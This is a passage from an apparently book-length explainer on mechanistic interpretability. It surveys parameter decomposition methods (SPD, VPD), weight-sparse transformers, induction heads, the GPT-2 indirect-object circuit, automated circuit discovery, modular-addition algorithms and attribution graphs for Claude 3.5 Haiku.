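This worked on three toy networks but was unlikely to work on a language model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems. Every piece is as large as the whole model, so a thousand pieces take a thousand times the memory. The result depends heavily on k, and nobody knows the right k in advance for a real network. The estimates are also often poor predictions of what removing a piece would do.

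Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses much smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one matrices, each of which is the product of two lists of numbers, U and V:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ.

When the matrix acts on an activation x, each piece contributes U(V·x). So V is the direction the piece reads from, and U is the direction it writes to. If the matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each piece can be described with 2,000 numbers, compared with a million for the full matrix. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which matters if the network uses superposition.

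The pentagon network is a good test because its matrix has only two rows but represents five features. The right pieces are the five columns, each of which reads one feature and writes that feature's direction. SPD could use up to 20 pieces. Five matched the columns in direction and came within 1% of their length on average, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. APD's pieces were about 10% too short. The team then inserted a second matrix that passes its two inputs on unchanged. SPD correctly described this matrix with two pieces, while APD failed on this network.

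The two methods disagreed on another network, which computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Both found one piece per function in the weights leading into the neurons. For the weights leading out, APD also found 100 pieces, but SPD found 50 that the network seems to use together, so they amount to a single block. The researchers had not been sure which result to expect, but they now think APD was wrong because k was badly chosen. APD's answer had looked sensible, so a tidy set of pieces is weak evidence that a method has worked.

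### Why random removal isn't enough

SPD has no k. Instead, it learns to predict which pieces an input needs, and tests the prediction by removing random amounts of the rest. When the team tried this on language models, they found that it missed serious faults. Their next method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a harsher test. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train it as follows:

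1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder, Δ, so that the total is always exact. Training pushes Δ towards zero.
2. Give the model's activations to a second network, which assigns each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token.
3. Multiply each piece by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 stays whole whatever r is, and a piece with g = 0 can stay, shrink or disappear. The remainder always has g = 0.
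4. Choose the values of r in two ways. One is at random, as in SPD. The other is an "adversary", a procedure that adjusts them to push the output as far as possible from the original model's.
5. Train the pieces and the second network to keep the output close to the original under both choices, with a penalty on importance so that few pieces count as needed.

Random removal can miss weights that a model needs. Suppose that a weight of 10 carries a signal to a later step, and that the model answers correctly as long as the signal is at least 1. A decomposition splits this weight into ten equal pieces and gives each an importance of zero. Random removal multiplies each piece by a random number between 0 and 1, so the signal is 5 on average and falls below 1 only about once in 3.6 million trials. Training would therefore almost never reveal that the model needs this weight. An adversary can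 set all ten multipliers to zero, which removes the signal and exposes the mistake.

Removing all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would catch this mistake too, but it would miss needed pieces whose effects cancel. On the input (1,1), the two-neuron network's output is 2 − 2 = 0. If we remove both output weights, the output is still 0, so both look unneeded, but removing only one gives −2 or 2. VPD therefore requires the output to stay the same no matter which combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces we remove.

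This requirement also prevents cheating by inventing, for each training input, a separate piece that reproduces the model's output on that input and is labeled as needed only there. Such pieces would reconstruct the outputs perfectly but would not explain how the model works. They would fail the test because switching on the pieces invented for other inputs would ruin the output. If pieces pass, researchers can in principle combine their explanations of different inputs into one account of the model.

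A separate penalty discourages pieces that have two unrelated roles. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed that some pieces did one thing when their activation was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative, much as a neuron can. The penalty is slightly larger for one piece needed on half of all tokens than for two pieces each needed on a quarter.

An adversarial test can also be too strict. Suppose 100 pieces that an input doesn't really use each shift a logit by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Random removal typically shifts the total by about 0.3. An adversary that keeps all the upward pieces and removes all the downward ones shifts it by 5, but someone editing the model would be unlikely to choose that combination. To limit how closely the adversary can tailor its choices to each input, the researchers' main evaluation makes it use the same choices for a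 whole batch. They have not settled how much robustness a decomposition needs.

### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a large collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices but left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and activations to logits. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

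They then removed various pieces of the model and measured how well it still predicted text. The last column gives the fraction of its original training that the model had completed when it first reached the same loss.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
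| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the pieces that have any importance, the probability of the correct token falls to about 79% of its original value on a typical token. The percentages in the last column look worse because a model improves very slowly late in training, so even a rise of 0.01 lowers them by 18 points. GPT-4 scored about 10% on the same measure when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaced one layer's activations. VPD's figures cover all the layers at once, but its model is small and probably much easier to divide.

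The adversarial results are less encouraging. The team used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the output moved from the original. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the divergence was 0.83, rising to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore destroys the model's predictions, and a longer search finds these combinations. The decomposition passes a harder test than SPD's, but it doesn't meet the standard that motivated the method.

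### How the pieces compare with transcoders

When the researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD degraded the model less than transcoders with the same number of active parts, under three different ways of counting parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer separately. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's advantage disappeared, and the best transcoders did better than VPD under the conditions they had been trained for. In one such comparison, the loss rose by 0.23 with transcoders and 0.42 with VPD.

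Those transcoders did badly when their inputs differed from the ones they had trained on. Some had trained on the original model's activations, and the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations already altered by the transcoders in earlier layers. Others had trained on altered activations and did badly on the original ones, apparently because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate their own layers. With VPD, the loss rose by between 0.32 and 0.42 in all conditions. This is better evidence for VPD than the original comparison, since a part that really performs some of the network's computation should not depend on errors elsewhere.

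VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (on a slightly different count from the one that gave 10,000). The number of transcoder features in use, by contrast, grew roughly in line with the number available. Although the number of VPD pieces in use is stable, a second training run does not find quite the same pieces.

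To compare how readable the parts are, the researchers showed a language model several passages, all but one of which activated the same part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, as long as importances below 0.1 were ignored.

### Attention spread over several heads

Weight pieces have a clearer advantage in attention layers, which transcoders leave unexplained. To score an earlier token, an attention head multiplies a "query", computed from the current token, by a "key", computed from the earlier one. Queries and keys have their own weight matrices. If both matrices are sums of pieces, the score is a sum over pairs of pieces. Leaving out an adjustment for the distance between the tokens, each pair contributes

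(x·V_query) × (U_query·U_key) × (V_key·y),

where x is the activation at the current token and y is the activation at the earlier one. The outer factors measure how active the two pieces are, and the middle one measures how strongly they interact in a particular head. Each matrix holds the weights of all the heads in its layer, so a single piece can act in several heads.

In the model's second layer, VPD found a query piece and a key piece that direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Both are needed on nearly every token. Removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect. One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and a researcher who studied heads one at a time would probably call it the previous-token head without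 looking for a mechanism shared across heads.

The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and common linking words. Together, they direct attention to boundaries in the text. The query piece's role therefore depends on which key piece it interacts with.

Another query piece is active on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when a word like "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "there is", because the key pieces it interacts with respond to those words. Its activation alone would suggest that it detects linking verbs in general. The mechanism is rather crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

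### Tracing two predictions

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues, again using an adversary, narrowed the pieces needed for this prediction to 150. They then traced the two strongest influences on "her" backwards through the network. One carries information about being female from "princess" to the next position, through attention in the last layer. The other responds to the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. When they removed a single piece of the first path from the full model, the model's top answer became "his".

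Without the adversary, the same search leaves only six pieces, which form much the same two paths. These six give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. But when an adversary chooses which of the other pieces to keep, the probability falls below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150 pieces. The six pieces can produce the answer, but they leave out whatever the model does to suppress other answers.

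In the second example, the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". Removing two MLP pieces lowers this to 0.046 and raises the probability of other closing symbols, such as ")". Without these pieces, the model can apparently still detect that something needs closing but can't determine which symbol to use.

This example is also the best direct evidence for adversarial testing. Removing the second layer's attention output pieces from the full model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so that layer's attention clearly matters. In the reduced set of 158 pieces, the adversarial test gives a similar probability, 0.021, but the simple test, which removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces together, gives almost exactly 1. Someone relying on the simple test would have concluded that the second layer's attention was irrelevant.

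Both accounts are incomplete. The researchers followed only some of the paths, and the strength of each connection is a local estimate for one prompt. They still need to explain how the pieces combine inside nonlinear steps.

### Editing a weight matrix by hand

If a piece has a clear role, changing its weights should change the model in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons such as ":)" and "=(". They chose one of six pieces in the third layer that are active on an emoticon's first character and left its reading direction V alone. They then replaced its writing direction U with a new one, U′, that favours the letter "o":

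W′ = W − UVᵀ + U′Vᵀ.

The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The change had to work through V because colons have many other uses, and always putting "o" after a colon would ruin ordinary text.

The team also fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small addition to the weights. With ten examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change near emoticons than the hand edit, but more in other text. With 947 examples, it did better in both places. The hand edit needed no training, but the decomposition behind it needed a great deal, and the team used the edited piece to find the examples for LoRA. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the side effects of the two methods as similarly low but notes a gap in performance. The team also says it picked a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces. The edit therefore shows that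 this piece does roughly what the team thought, but not that hand editing is a good way to correct models.

### What it costs to split a model

Splitting a model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, already took a lot of computation. The second network, which predicts the importance of each piece, has about 540 million weights by the dimensions given in the paper, eight times as many as the model under study. Training used 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what the model had been trained on, and every step required several runs of the model. At least three settings usually need careful tuning for each new model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest splitting a model only for a narrow range of text, which might take much less computation but would miss pieces used only on other text.

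The method also has gaps. Each rank-one piece covers only one matrix, so researchers have to group pieces to describe a mechanism that spans several. The current procedure groups only pieces needed at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms that connect different positions. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, so researchers use the penalties as a proxy.

### Training a network to come apart

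The alternative is to train a network whose weights are easier to separate. OpenAI's circuit for closing quotation marks, described earlier, comes from such a network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and is less able to mix unrelated things.

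The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with everything else fixed at its average. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well. The complete circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so researchers might be able to find the circuit by reading the weights, without first choosing a task.

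Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head triggers the second closing bracket if the average is high enough. If the signal is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Among 100 tokens, they give only 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The circuit should therefore close long nested lists with only one bracket, and the full model does make this error. Gao and colleagues also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list.

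Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day. The bracket circuit would be hard to find from the weights alone, because its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the model. On more complex tasks, concepts are still spread across several components that also do other things. The researchers also say that fixing components at their average values is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing.

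Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers do not expect the method to produce a leading model or to explain one completely.

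Its value for ordinary models therefore depends on whether they work in similar ways. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, which is encouraging, though models can share a weakness without sharing a circuit. For a more direct test, the team trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and carried the change over to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments show that the sparse model can help to find directions that control the dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The researchers call the results preliminary.

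A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether single weights can be explained in one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense language model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. To use the same approach on an ordinary model, researchers would first need to rewrite its weights in terms of interpretable pieces, which parameter decomposition attempts to do.

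## How do the parts work together to produce a behaviour?

Knowing what a weight, neuron or feature represents does not fully explain how a model behaves. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has features for the sum 4 + 5. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the effects of these features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that by default they push the model towards answering "9". But the model correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Other features represent that a multiplication is still to come, and the "4 + 5" features then also activate later steps that use 9 as an intermediate result. The label "4 + 5" would appear in both cases, so a list of labels alone would not be enough to predict the answer.

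An explanation of a behaviour has to include which parts act on which, in what order, and how their effects combine. The best-studied examples range from a pair of attention heads to graphs with hundreds of features, and they vary greatly in how much of the behaviour they explain.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

Induction heads, which make "B" more likely after "A B … A", depend on another head in an earlier layer. For example, a language model's tokenizer may split "Dursleys", a name from the opening of *Harry Potter*, into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the name has appeared once, and the text has just reached "urs" for the second time.

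1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "leys" now carries the information that "urs" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "urs" searches for a position with that information. Its query represents "urs", and the key at the first "leys" matches it.
3. The head attends to the first "leys" and raises the logit of "leys" as the next token.

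A model with only one layer can't do this, because the key at "leys" contains nothing about the token before it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's logit. The sequence is random so that phrases memorised in training don't help the model predict the next token.

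Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then hardly changed. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. A model also became better at finishing "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", a mistake induction would produce because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". One-layer models never developed induction heads or much in-context learning.

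The timing could still be a coincidence of a deeper cause. Perhaps this is when layers learn to work together at all, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. To test the link, the team changed how attention heads compute their keys:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. This puts information about the previous token into the key without the help of another head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. The team also removed induction heads from small models that had no MLP layers, and almost all of their in-context learning disappeared. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

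Later ablations filled part of that gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. One with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect, so the drop in performance was not simply due to the number of heads removed.

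Researchers have also begun to explain why induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training can move its weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the induction head's appearance. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the length of the text.

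The two-head mechanism is simple and well supported, but Redwood Research's scrubbing test suggests it is only an outline of what the heads do.

### Who receives the drink?

Induction heads also appear in a larger circuit, where they have a different role. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model does this, using sentences built from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

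They searched backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only what one head sends along chosen paths. For each head, they took its activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, fed it only into the final logits, and left the other heads as they were. Three late heads turned out to do most to favour the right name. The researchers then asked which earlier heads influence those three, and so on back towards the input. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

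| Class | What the heads do in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the text, read this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" ("S" is for the subject) |
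| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Supply the name if the usual name movers are missing |

The team tested each class of heads according to its supposed role. For example, if name movers copy whatever they attend to, they should copy names in general. When the team simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

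The signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads could be the name "John", or the place where "John" first occurred. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on other sentences. Changing the position information did at least 88% as much damage as interfering with the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing only the name did less than 8% as much. So these heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John". An induction head would normally help to predict the next token, here by repeating whatever came after the first "John". In this circuit, later heads instead use its output to avoid a name, a role that the label "induction head" doesn't reveal.

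### Three scores for a circuit

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for judging the circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. For any set of parts K, let F(K) be the average logit difference when only those parts are left working. To compute F, they replaced the activation of every other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's performance, F(C), to be close to the full model's, F(M). F(M) was 3.56 and F(C) was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

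A circuit can be faithful and still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose that head A and head B can each produce a logit difference of 3 without the other, and that someone proposes a circuit containing only A:

| | Whole model (A and B) | Proposed circuit (A only) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 3 | 3 |
| A removed | 3 | 0 |

Completeness rules this circuit out. It requires the circuit and the model to remain similar after the same parts K have been removed from both, whichever parts of the circuit those are:

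incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

Minimality guards against the opposite fault of including parts that do nothing. For each part v, there must be some set K such that removing v as well as K makes a real difference:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|.

If the circuit contains both A and B, removing A alone has no effect. But after B is removed, removing A lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit.

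The GPT-2 circuit did well on minimality, since every part could change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though some by little more. It also seemed complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

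A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, which makes it more faithful than the full circuit. But removing random heads or whole classes of heads shows that it is much less complete, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse account. All three scores also depend on choices such as what replaces the missing activations.

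The explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence made GPT-2 prefer "John" 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when John was mentioned an extra time instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this trick without knowing about the circuit. Their explanation also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any single one after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all of them were removed.

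### Letting a program do the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) turned this kind of search into an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success, and the program does the patching:

1. Draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.
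2. Start at the output and work back towards the input.
3. At each edge, replace the information it carries with the information from a corrupted prompt, and measure how much the output changes.
4. If the change is below a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.

The surviving edges form the proposed circuit. ACDC recovered most of the structure that people had found by hand, including for the task with Mary and John. It also produced an outline of how GPT-2 small chooses gendered pronouns. Sawant and Krejčí describe ACDC as rediscovering complete circuits, which is a stronger claim than the original paper makes.

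Deleting edges one at a time can miss substitutes. In the example above, ACDC could delete head A's edge first, since head B still supplies the answer, and would then have to keep B's edge. The result would be faithful but incomplete. ACDC also does not show what the surviving edges do. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to discover that the induction heads were sending a position.

### Adding numbers on a circle

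For a very small network, researchers can sometimes write down the algorithm as a formula, as well as map how the parts connect. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

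It turns each number into an angle. For a number a and a frequency k, the angle is wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the angle's cosine and sine. It then multiplies these to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers do this part. The final matrices then score every possible answer c:

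cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This is largest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, so its cosine is 1.

An ordinary 12-hour clock is easier to work through by hand. Each hour is 30°, so to add 9 and 5 we use angles of 270° and 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The formulas give

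cos(w(a + b)) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
sin(w(a + b)) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

which is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The score for c = 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1 (after rounding), as it should be. But 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock both score 0.87, so a little noise could lead to a wrong answer. The remedy is to add the scores from a second circle, with a different frequency. If each hour is 150° on this circle, the scores depend on the distance between c and the right answer as follows:

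| Distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First circle (30° per hour) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Second circle (150° per hour) | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The correct answer's lead over the next-highest-scoring answer grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers, a single circle would give a lead of only about 0.002. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

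The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's logits across every pair of inputs and every possible answer. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas raised the already tiny loss by 3% and changed no answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform considerably worse, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP layer that carry the five cosines and five sines made the network do worse than random guessing.

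The account also helped to explain grokking, the name researchers give to delayed success in training. The network soon got every training example right, but it failed on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it quite suddenly succeeded. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did during training with only its five frequencies and without them. The network memorised the examples during the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the circular mechanism while its results on new pairs stayed poor. From about 9,400 passes, weight decay, a pressure in training towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers, and the results on new pairs improved. These measurements required knowing the final mechanism, so they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

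### A clock or a pizza

A complete explanation of one network may not fit another that does the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method just described, which they call the Clock. They then fixed the attention weights so that the network could not use attention to multiply. It still learned to add perfectly, by a method they call the Pizza.

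The Pizza method also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoint between 8 and 6, because both pairs add up to 2 o'clock. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line nearest to the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

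The two methods give different scores to an answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. These three sums all come to 2 o'clock:

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

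The numbers 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The Pizza therefore can't distinguish between any answers, and a network needs other circles on which the two numbers are not opposite. The Pizza network was right 33% of the time with one circle left and 91% of the time with three. The Clock network was right every time with three.

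When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula might well have taken 75% as rough confirmation of it.

Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention mechanism worked and found a sharp boundary between networks that learned the two methods. Networks with more attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch to it. The two methods don't account for every network, however. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among deeper ones. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

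Several papers have looked for a common principle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis from modular addition to other mathematical groups, including groups of permutations, by treating their elements as transformations, such as rotations, that a network composes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. It notes that, even for plain modular addition, one-layer MLPs had seemed to use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of these frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage.

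Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail we want. Both formulas contain cos(w(a + b − c)), so both compare a + b with c as positions on a circle. That description is enough to explain why the networks get the right answers, but we couldn't predict from it that one of them struggles with 10 + 4.

### Attribution graphs

Nobody can write down a formula like this for a large language model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead trace how the model produces one token on one prompt. They first build a replacement model by substituting the features of a cross-layer transcoder for the MLP neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.

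The replacement model often disagrees with the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested an 18-layer model, smaller than Haiku, on text where it predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. Haiku's replacement may not match any more often, because its transcoder had a larger reconstruction error than the smaller model's (21.7% compared with 11.5%).

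Ameisen and colleagues therefore make the graphs from a corrected version, which they build separately for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because it is built to do so, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

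With attention fixed, the influences on a feature add up. Each edge in the graph is the activation of one feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to another. If a "say Austin" feature receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a Texas feature, 1 × 1 = 1 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.5 from an error node, its total input is 3.5, and the graph shows how much came from each source. The full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. They then group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

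The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost groups of features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They choose the labels and groups before seeing these results. Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. But when the researchers made the same change in the corrected version and in the original, the results were similar one layer later and then diverged.

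### From Dallas to Austin, and 36 + 59

The graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas has two main branches. "Dallas" activates features for Texas, while "capital" activates features for saying a capital. Both branches promote "say Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude gave answers that weren't capitals. These results agree with the earlier swap from Texas to California. But the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut at the same time.

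The graph for 36 + 59 shows how Claude combines a rough sum with an exact last digit. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to one for sums ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The same features appeared in the graph for the conversation where Claude then described adding by the method taught in school.

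The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries because a single feature of this kind can't recognise a sum directly. A feature's input, before the threshold, is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both positive, at least one of the other two must be positive. So a feature that responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6.

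Interventions supported the two-path explanation, though not perfectly. Suppressing the features for a final 6 left the rough sum intact and changed the answer to 98, as if Claude had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the final 9 should likewise have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but Claude answered 91.

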